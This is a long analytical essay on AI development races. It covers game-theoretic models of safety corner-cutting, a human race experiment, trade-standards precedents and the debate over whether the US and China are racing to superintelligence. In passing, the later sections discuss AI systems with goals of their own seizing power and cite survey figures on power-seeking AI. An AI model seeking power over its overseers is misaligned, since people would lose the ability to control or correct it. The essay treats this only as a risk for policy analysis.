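When the risk from acting unsafely is between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe conduct spreads even though both developers would be better off safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and a rule that enforces safety within it makes both developers richer. Above 78 per cent, the danger alone deters unsafe conduct, so the rule changes nothing. Below 33 per cent, the rule makes both developers worse off, because each earns 50 instead of the 60 they could have earned without it.

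This last result depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues' "social welfare" is the average payoff of the developers, so harm to customers or bystanders doesn't lower it. If each disaster also caused outsiders losses equal to the whole prize, and those losses counted, the lower threshold would fall from 33 per cent to about 11. If outsiders lost ten times the prize, it would fall below 2. The result also depends on treating a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast as if it were 1.5 times as large. If the prize were worth the same whenever it came, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above zero. The model shows that a safety rule can be wasteful when the danger is small and speed is valuable in itself, but it gives little support to the idea that regulators should tolerate a one-in-four chance of disaster.

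Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone. With five developers, the lower threshold stays at 33 per cent but the upper one rises to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who cuts safety and wins. Reciprocity doesn't help. Han and colleagues include developers who start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move, but by the time they respond, an unsafe opponent is already one round ahead, which is enough to win.

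The results change when the prize is so distant that ordinary market income matters more. Speed drops out of the formulas, and the chance of detecting unsafe work becomes important. A careful developer also has time to respond to a careless one by cutting safety itself. In Han and colleagues' example, safety costs each developer half of its market income. Without any monitoring, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones as long as the risk is below 50 per cent, but conditionally safe developers, which cut safety only in response to others, already have the advantage above 25 per cent. Between those two levels, competitors can be more careful than their profits justify. Frontier developers sell products today and also hope for a much larger prize later, so it is hard to say which version describes them better.

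### Careful if the other is careful

The 50 per cent row of the table is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer earns more by being unsafe whatever the other does (75 instead of 50 against a safe rival, 37.5 instead of nothing against an unsafe one), so both end up with 37.5 when they could have had 50. In the 70 per cent row, a developer with a safe rival earns more by being safe (50 instead of 45), but it would still choose to be unsafe against an unsafe rival. This is an assurance game, in which each player would be safe if sure that the other would be. With these payoffs, the dilemma becomes an assurance game when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is 67 per cent for a speed of 1.5.

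In both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, a developer can say that it would like everyone to be careful. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would cut corners even if it knew that its rival would not. Only in an assurance game can it truthfully say that its rival's conduct is what prevents it from being careful, because there it would choose safety if it were confident enough that its rival would too. At a 70 per cent risk, safety is the better choice only if the developer is at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will be safe. At a 90 per cent risk, it needs to be only 18 per cent sure.

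Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and most of them correspond to entries in such a table. Competitors are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot if all are careful, lose a lot if all are careless, lose little by being careful when a rival cheats, and gain little by cheating when a rival is careful. In the 70 per cent row, the cheat gains nothing, but a careful developer loses everything if its rival cheats, so it needs to be very sure that its rival will be careful too.

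In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said when asked that he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Their answers fit an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because players in both prefer joint restraint to joint haste. We could tell the two apart only by seeing what a firm did after its rivals had stopped.

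### When disaster strikes everyone

In the model so far, a disaster harms only the careless developer that causes it. Han and colleagues also test a version in which a careful developer loses some or all of its earnings when its careless rival has a disaster. Sharing the danger gives a competitor little reason for restraint if it cannot remove that danger. If the final prize dominates, the thresholds do not move, since a careful developer facing a careless one has already lost the race and has almost nothing left to lose. If market income dominates, unsafe conduct becomes more common, because being careful no longer protects a developer's earnings from disaster. A careless developer can still survive another's disaster in this version, so it does not represent a catastrophe that harms everyone.

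In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two firms in which a catastrophe would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Each firm's profit grows with its own technology and shrinks as its rival's improves. The risk of catastrophe comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it disappears only when both firms have stopped.

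At any moment, a firm can compare the percentage gain in profits from further progress with the chance that this progress brings disaster. If another month of work would raise profits by 3 per cent and carry a 1 per cent risk, the firm will continue whatever its rival does. If the work would raise profits by 1 per cent and carry a 3 per cent risk, the firm wants to stop only if its rival also stops, because stopping alone would give up the profit and leave the danger in place. When the risk is high enough, the firms face a coordination problem.

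Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can solve this problem if each sees immediately when the other stops and each knows that the other is rational. A firm left racing alone would stop once the risk outweighed the gain. Its rival can foresee this, so the rival can stop first and rely on the firm to follow. Both therefore stop by the time the percentage gain has fallen to the level of the risk. A firm without a rival would also continue for a while, and in several versions of the model it stops at about the same point as the two competitors. Under these favourable conditions, rivalry adds little to the danger. However, the firms consider only their own profits when deciding to stop, so the public might want development to end much earlier.

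If news that a rival has stopped travels too slowly, each firm may keep racing because it expects the other to, and disaster is then certain. Faster news rules this out, but each firm would still prefer to stop second. In a simplified version of the model, a firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. At intermediate trust, better monitoring can do harm at first, because it makes waiting for the other firm to stop more attractive than stopping first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar danger in slow responses, because the longer a firm can advance before its rival reacts, the larger the lead it gains by breaking a mutual slowdown.

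Rivalry is not the only reason firms rush, since a firm with no competitors could still be impatient for returns. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest with rivals from this impatience and from a firm's neglect of the danger it creates for others.

### More teams, closer races and better information

The models above mostly treat competitors as equals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let teams differ in skill. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended and does not cause a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is how much the teams dislike one another's success. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

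Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times *e*. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The two effects balance when

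safety = μ/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. If μ is 1 and enmity is complete, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. With half as much enmity, two teams would take no risk at all.

Knowledge of teams' capabilities generally increases the danger in this model. If μ is 2 and enmity is complete, two ignorant teams again take no risk. Once each team learns its own capability, the formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster, because weak teams cut safety to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the chance is 42 per cent, because the leading team can see how close its rival is, and in a close race it would risk losing if it were very cautious. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its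 own capability and skill matters a great deal, since the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut safety.

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information and Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency concern different facts, though they seem to conflict. Armstrong and colleagues warn that rivals who learn how advanced the others are may be tempted to cut corners if the race is close. Fudenberg and Koh focus on whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped, which it must know before it can safely stop too. An inspector who confirmed that a company had halted a training run, without revealing how good its models were, would provide the useful information and withhold much of the dangerous kind.

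A close race can be less dangerous than one with a wider gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, because it has too little to gain from the gamble. A trailing state that is highly hostile and not far behind will cut corners to get ahead, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. Holding a rival back could therefore make it more or less reckless, depending on the size of the gap and the hostility between the two states.

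Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety research can partly or wholly undo its own benefit. Suppose that a technology is so dangerous that neither state will use it. If researchers halve the danger, both states may decide to deploy the technology, and the overall chance of disaster may rise from zero to a considerable level. Economists call this risk compensation. It applies only while competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, because making those technologies safer helps once competitors are already using them.

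### A race between people

These models rest on assumptions about how competitors decide. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of the race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants were 28 on average, and 44 per cent of those in the main analysis were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more.

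Participants read that they represented companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each member of a pair chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. When they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Whoever had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied took 50 each. A winner, or a player who tied, could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

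Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels. Those in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, chose it 64 per cent of the time.

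The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions. The clearest is that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe as after the opponent had chosen Safe. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair its own baseline. In an analysis of that type, the effect was less than half as large and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the apparent response may therefore reflect some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later, though this link weakened when the analysis took more of the race into account.

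The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the four main analyses that included race position. In the two simpler analyses, players in the lead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The pattern also disappeared when the player's own previous choice had been Unsafe.

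Fernández Domingos and Han attribute trailing players' behaviour to fear of falling behind, but the rules of the game alone could explain it. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher payment for unsafe choices at almost no risk. A company that released a dangerous model and came second would still be held responsible for it.

The rules also made a single unsafe choice very profitable. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. A player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the race outright. After allowing for the risk of a setback, that player could expect about 103 units in the 60 per cent group and 99 in the 90 per cent group. Because the gain was so large in both groups, it is less surprising that the difference in risk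 had so little effect.

For states and firms, the experiment mainly shows that unsafe choices can be common among people with no particular taste for risk, and it suggests that people copy an unsafe opponent. It does not show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because everyone had a rival and the researchers varied only the risk. They also did not test a version without the language of supremacy, so the effect of the incentive cannot be separated from the effect of the race narrative. A frontier developer has engineers, lawyers and a board, it can talk to its rivals and customers, and much of the harm from its failures would fall on others. Having more at stake might make it more cautious, but being able to pass on the harm might make it less so. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as players and extends it to more than two companies. The models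 followed more extreme policies than people did, so they are poor substitutes for human decision-makers in such studies.

### What trade did to labour and environmental standards

Governments have competed for investment and exports for decades, and critics of free trade long predicted that they would compete by weakening protections for workers and the environment. There is some evidence that this happened, but not enough to show a general race to the bottom.

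The strongest evidence that rivalry leads competitors to lower their standards concerns labour. The economists Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) compared 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that a country's labour standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. A recession or political trend that affected many countries at once could also produce this pattern, although the researchers tried to account for that.

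Trade can also raise standards. Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash (2009) studied 90 developing countries over nearly the same period and found that those exporting to countries with strict labour laws had stricter laws themselves. The link was weaker for practice than for written law, the reverse of what Davies and Vadlamannati found. Prakash and Matthew Potoski (2006) found a similar effect for ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for managing a company's environmental impact, which spread to countries whose main export markets had already adopted it. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, because carmakers had to meet California's strict exhaust limits to sell cars there. Congress later moved the national limits closer to California's.

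The feared losses from strict environmental rules were often small. A 1995 review by Adam Jaffe and colleagues found little evidence that American environmental regulation had greatly harmed the competitiveness of the country's manufacturers, partly because compliance was a small share of most firms' costs. But Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) showed that the American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. Strict rules can therefore drive some production abroad, but this does not show that governments lowered their standards in response.

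The findings on exports support Askell and colleagues' point about ordinary products, that competition does not push standards down when buyers or the governments of large markets insist on them. The EU's AI Act relies on the same principle by binding every provider that sells in Europe. But exporters of shirts or cars compete for sales year after year, and nobody wins the market for good. This competition is much more like Han and colleagues' long race for market income than the short race for a prize, so the trade record is a weaker guide if AI developers or governments believe that being first will settle the contest. Importers can also inspect a car's exhaust more easily than test a model for dangerous abilities.

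The gap between law and practice may carry over better to AI. In trade, competitive pressure showed up more in weak enforcement than in weaker laws. An AI company under similar pressure could keep its published promise to test every model but give its testers less time.

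## Are states in an AI race, and would winning it serve them?

Models of racing usually assume that the competitors want the same prize and would be glad to win it. Both assumptions are open to dispute in the case of the United States and China. A politician who says that America cannot slow down because China will not is making two independent factual claims: that China is racing towards the same goal, and that the United States would do better by racing than by holding back.

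### Competing in AI and racing to superintelligence

Hardly anyone denies that American and Chinese organisations compete for customers, engineers, chips, technical standards and military advantage. The disputed claim is that both governments are trying to be first to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, because the winner would then dominate the world indefinitely. Only a contest of that kind has a point at which somebody wins. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts a state as racing only if the wish to reach AGI before others drives most of what it does about frontier AI. It adds that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because growth has no such point.

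Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the strong claim began as a fiction. He concluded that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He found no support for it in China's public rhetoric, or in the public evidence on investment and the concentration of resources. He does see a race among American firms, and titled another article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

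Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American side of the story to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly because some officials expected AGI soon and thought that whoever had it first would keep the advantage. By then, Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, concern about anyone misusing advanced AI had narrowed to concern about China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

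Some of the people who spread the claim that China is racing stood to gain from it, through contracts or lighter regulation. But companies can also profit from warning about a real threat, so a profit motive does not settle whether the claim is true.

### What China says it wants

The idea of an international contest also appears in Chinese policy. In its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, called AI a new focus of international competition. It noted that the leading developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for their competitiveness and security, and set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. One stated purpose was to "build China's first-mover advantage". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in a set of lecture slides titled *AGI*, put that phrase directly below Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever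 leads in AI will rule the world. But aiming to lead an industry by 2030 is different from planning to build superintelligence before anyone else and use it to dominate them.

China's leaders have mentioned general AI since then, but briefly. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, said that the country should attach importance to developing it and to preventing its risks. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should mobilise national resources for AI and become self-reliant in it, with an emphasis on applications. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy, such as a usage rate above 70 per cent for AI agents and intelligent devices by 2027. According to Transformer, it did not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised only to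 "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

Even these mentions may refer to something less dramatic than English readers suppose. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe an ordinary chatbot. In the party newspaper, the state planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All three spread through the economy over decades, and in the case of electricity no country emerged as the winner.

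Some Chinese companies do state the same goals as their American rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) includes Alibaba among the established firms aiming for superintelligence, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they are pursuing AGI. But they have far less money for it. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Wire China reported no sign that the Chinese government was making a major investment in a Manhattan-type project, and Transformer found no concerted move to centralize control of the country's computing power.

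Low spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese firms can buy. A government that badly wanted superintelligence but could not get the chips might also concentrate on applications and efficient models. Official documents would not mention a secret programme, though a very large data centre is difficult to hide. The sceptical assessments also agree partly because they repeat Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading of the evidence. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the "triple risk" paper with a third author, and both works cite Ó hÉigeartaigh on this point.

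The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes the opposite view and sees two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh can agree about the companies, and their disagreement about the states depends partly on what each means by a race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the United States as investing in an arms race and China as competing mainly through innovation and platforms. China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, for example. On that description, both countries are competing hard, but for different things.

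It is also unclear whether the American government itself is racing to superintelligence. In 2025 the Trump administration declared a race for "global dominance" in AI, but one of its AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China can help America win, though people who fear a Chinese superintelligence would see such sales as a step towards losing. The administration later allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

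Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave other reasons in mid-2025 to think that no race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. These conditions could change within a year or two. So far, the evidence best fits intense commercial and military competition in which American companies openly pursue superintelligence, a few Chinese companies say they do too, and the Chinese government mostly has other priorities.

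### How talk of a race could start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of the race narrative. The narrative may be dangerous even if it is false, because governments act on it.

Suppose neither of two governments is trying to build superintelligence. Politicians in the first country announce that a race has begun and that its winner will dominate the world. Their government then subsidises data centres, restricts chip exports and puts AI into its armed forces. It may regard all this as defensive, but the second government cannot see its intentions and has heard the speeches about dominance, so it begins its own programme, perhaps in secret. When the first government finds out, its officials conclude that they were right about the race and increase their spending.

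Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to another, whose response leaves both less safe. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the race metaphor creates such a dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state that races may wrongly convince its rival that mutual restraint is impossible. The rival might then race even if it would have preferred an agreement.

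The narrative can also weaken people in each country who argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were advocating safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is direct evidence of the effect, which could occur even if neither government changed its spending.

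Something similar may have happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few. The United States went on to build a large missile force, and the Soviet Union later built one too. Even with access to archives, historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a reaction to the American one.

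For AI, two countries speeding up at the same time would prove little, because a breakthrough such as ChatGPT gives both a reason to hurry. Better evidence would be Chinese planning papers or officials' accounts that cite American statements or policies as the reason for a state AGI programme. A sudden change in Chinese policy, such as a state takeover of computing power, limits on researchers' travel or an end to the open release of models, would also be informative if it came soon after an American announcement and without a technical breakthrough at about the same time. If China made these changes before the announcement, or ignored it, that would count against the theory.

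The existing cases are ambiguous. The State Council wrote its 2017 plan with other countries' strategies in view, and the plan then alarmed Washington, so each side has already reacted to the other at least once. China has pushed harder to make its own advanced chips since the 2022 export controls, but it had made that a national goal years earlier. American talk of a race could plausibly cause China to seek superintelligence, and parts of that mechanism are visible, but nobody has shown that it has done so.

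Someone could accept all of this and still favor racing. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* examines the view that an all-out American effort is the country's best chance of seeing its values prevail, even if it provokes rivals. On this view, the benefit of winning outweighs the harm from a hostile reaction.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027. AI systems would then take over AI research and speed it up so much that AI could go from roughly human-level to far superior in a few months. A country with a lead of only months might therefore gain military technology that left its rivals helpless, such as superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear counter-attack.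 This would be a decisive strategic advantage, the usual term for a lead large enough to take control of everyone else.

Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could watch and control its population so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it, and that it could impose the same system abroad. He thought "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He argued that a lead would help with safety too, because a country that was well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time making its systems safe, while a country in a close race could not.

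Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a version of the case that depends less on total victory. In a 2025 essay on export controls, he argued that China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI even if the two countries' systems were equally good. Since China also has a large industrial base, parity in AI could give it a commanding lead overall, so democracies would need better models to avoid falling behind. He also suggested that a temporary lead might become lasting.

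Amadori and colleagues group such arguments under the "dominance doctrine" and compare it with two other views. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" agree that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, but expect humans to lose control of it. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power between states. A race for dominance makes sense only if a country can win it, which requires AI that is strong enough to defeat a nuclear-armed country and obedient enough to do so on its owner's behalf.

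### Higher risks and smaller gains

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether racing would serve a state's own interests, leaving aside whether it would be good for the world. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI may come soon and that much depends on who controls it. They then object that racing is more dangerous and less beneficial than its supporters claim, and that there are better alternatives. Each of these three objections changes the payoffs for two states that can either race or hold back. In the table, higher numbers are better for the state concerned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

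| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting higher risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After lowering the expected gains | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the alternatives | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the last is an assurance game.

Their first objection is about danger, and they list five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems with goals of their own might seize power. People in control of an obedient AGI might use it to do the same, and a rival might start a war to stop them. A series of smaller disruptions might overwhelm a society's ability to recover. Finally, people might hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer controlled anything important. Alignment research, which tries to make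 AI do what its makers intend, deals directly with only the first danger. The others also require laws, agreements and institutions, most of which take time to build.

A race would also weaken the technical research that is supposed to make it safe. Finding out that a model is dangerous is of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

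Supporters of racing have two good replies. The first is that most of these dangers exist anyway if the rival races, so a state that held back alone would give up the prize and still face most of the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state's own conduct affects whether its rival races, but that answer depends on how strong the evidence is for the self-fulfilling mechanism. The second reply, from Aschenbrenner, is that a leader can use its lead for safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, since a team with a clear lead can be more cautious than one in a close contest. Researchers may also need the most advanced models to learn how to control them.

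The leading state would have to want to spend its lead on alignment. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has said it aims for global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". A government that thinks this would be more likely to use its lead to get further ahead.

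The second objection is that a state may be unable to gain a decisive lead. A country with vastly better AI might be able to dominate one that only had today's systems, but a small lead might not be enough, and large leads are hard to keep. A rival could steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers. A rival could also learn from the model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The leader's success also shows competitors which approaches are worth trying. Arbel and Tokson give the example of DeepSeek, which released a "reasoning" model four months after OpenAI showed in September 2024 that this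 new type of model worked.

Military dominance might be just as hard to achieve. Many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to networks that hackers could reach, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

Supporters' best answer is again that AI may soon improve itself. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, a small lead could grow before anyone could copy it. Arbel and Tokson consider this the best case for a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the process. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, because they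 depend on factories and skills that a spy cannot copy. If AI comes to depend mainly on chips and power stations, a lead in AI may last longer too.

This objection should also reduce the fear of losing, but the table does not reflect that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because dominance is less likely, but they leave the payoff for holding back alone at 0. If the lone racer is less likely to dominate, the other state is less likely to be dominated. If this raised the other state's payoff from 0 to 2, and the other payoffs in the last row stayed the same, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced. If the payoff for holding back alone stays at 0, racing still has an advantage after the second objection, because it gives the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back and a higher one if the rival races.

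### Alternatives to racing

The argument therefore depends on the third objection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two alternatives, deterrence and cooperation. Under deterrence, each state would threaten to sabotage, hack or even bomb any project that came close to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction". Deterrence would slow everyone down without requiring trust, but it could also start a war if one side misjudged what was happening in the other's data centre. It would also work less well as developers learned to train powerful systems without huge facilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not decide whether states should try it.

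They are more confident about cooperation, such as shared safety research and enforceable limits on development, which is largely why they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. But they leave open how likely such cooperation is, and admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcing it. A supporter of racing can reply that the 5 assumes cooperation would work, which still has to be shown, and that an agreement one side could secretly break might be worth less than 3. Aschenbrenner's own plan was to negotiate from a winning position. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere, in return for rules on safety and non-proliferation. China would then have to trust that promise without any power to enforce it.

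If the numbers in the last row were exact, a state would do better by holding back as soon as it was more than one-third sure that its rival would do the same. Other numbers in the same order would give a very different threshold, so the table cannot show how much trust is enough. The ranking of the two worst outcomes matters just as much. If losing control of AI is far worse than losing to China, and two racing states are more likely to lose control than one, then both racing is the worst outcome, and restraint is the better choice even for a state that does not trust its rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials would rank the outcomes the other way. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and expect that some leaders might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

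### Losing, war and loss of control

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of an AI race for the United States. It could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of the technology. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new because AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, could have goals of its own.

The first danger, as Rendall and colleagues point out, is that the United States might lose, since at most one country can win. This is the weakest argument against racing, because a supporter of racing would say it is a reason to run faster. The argument is stronger if racing can be self-fulfilling. If China is not trying to build superintelligence, an American sprint could prompt it to start, and China could then win.

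Rendall and colleagues write that a country that expected its rival to gain decisive power might attack first, as states have done before. But leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the paper finds it hard to imagine either of two nuclear powers starting a war over data centres that appear harmless. An attack would be more likely, they think, if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In a simulation described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the US players blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. The ruling reflects an expert's expectation and is not evidence of what China would do.

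Some scholars think that speed could reduce the risk of war. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents conflicting views on whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when no government knows how far ahead its rival is. In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable. If the uncertain period is the main danger, shortening it may help, but it would also leave less time to agree on how to handle a crisis.

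The danger of losing control is the most serious of the three and the most disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such AI need not be superintelligent or succeed in taking power. Supporters of racing mostly accept that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be disastrous, but they expect researchers to solve the problem in time and would prefer that a cautious democracy face it. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

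They also propose that states share what they learn about controlling superintelligence, even with enemies, which does not require settling these disputes. Each state has a reason to share because none wants its rival to lose control of such a system. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A supporter of racing might still hesitate to share a method that also helped the rival build more useful AI.

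### What follows if a claim is false

A government might refuse to require six months of safety testing because it believes China would use the time to overtake its companies. If China is not pursuing the same goal, the government has more power over the outcome than it admits, and so comes closer to meeting the efficacy condition. If American companies are alone at the frontier of a race to superintelligence, they are still racing one another, but their government can bind all of them with one rule, which could delay the most dangerous systems everywhere.

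People who announce a race would also have a duty to find out whether there is one. If talk of a race can help to start it, a minister or chief executive who repeats the claim contributes to the risk and, under the contribution principle, shares responsibility for preventing it. Governments are well placed to check because they have intelligence services. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* warns that talk of inevitability gives governments an excuse to do nothing, as though the race had its own momentum.

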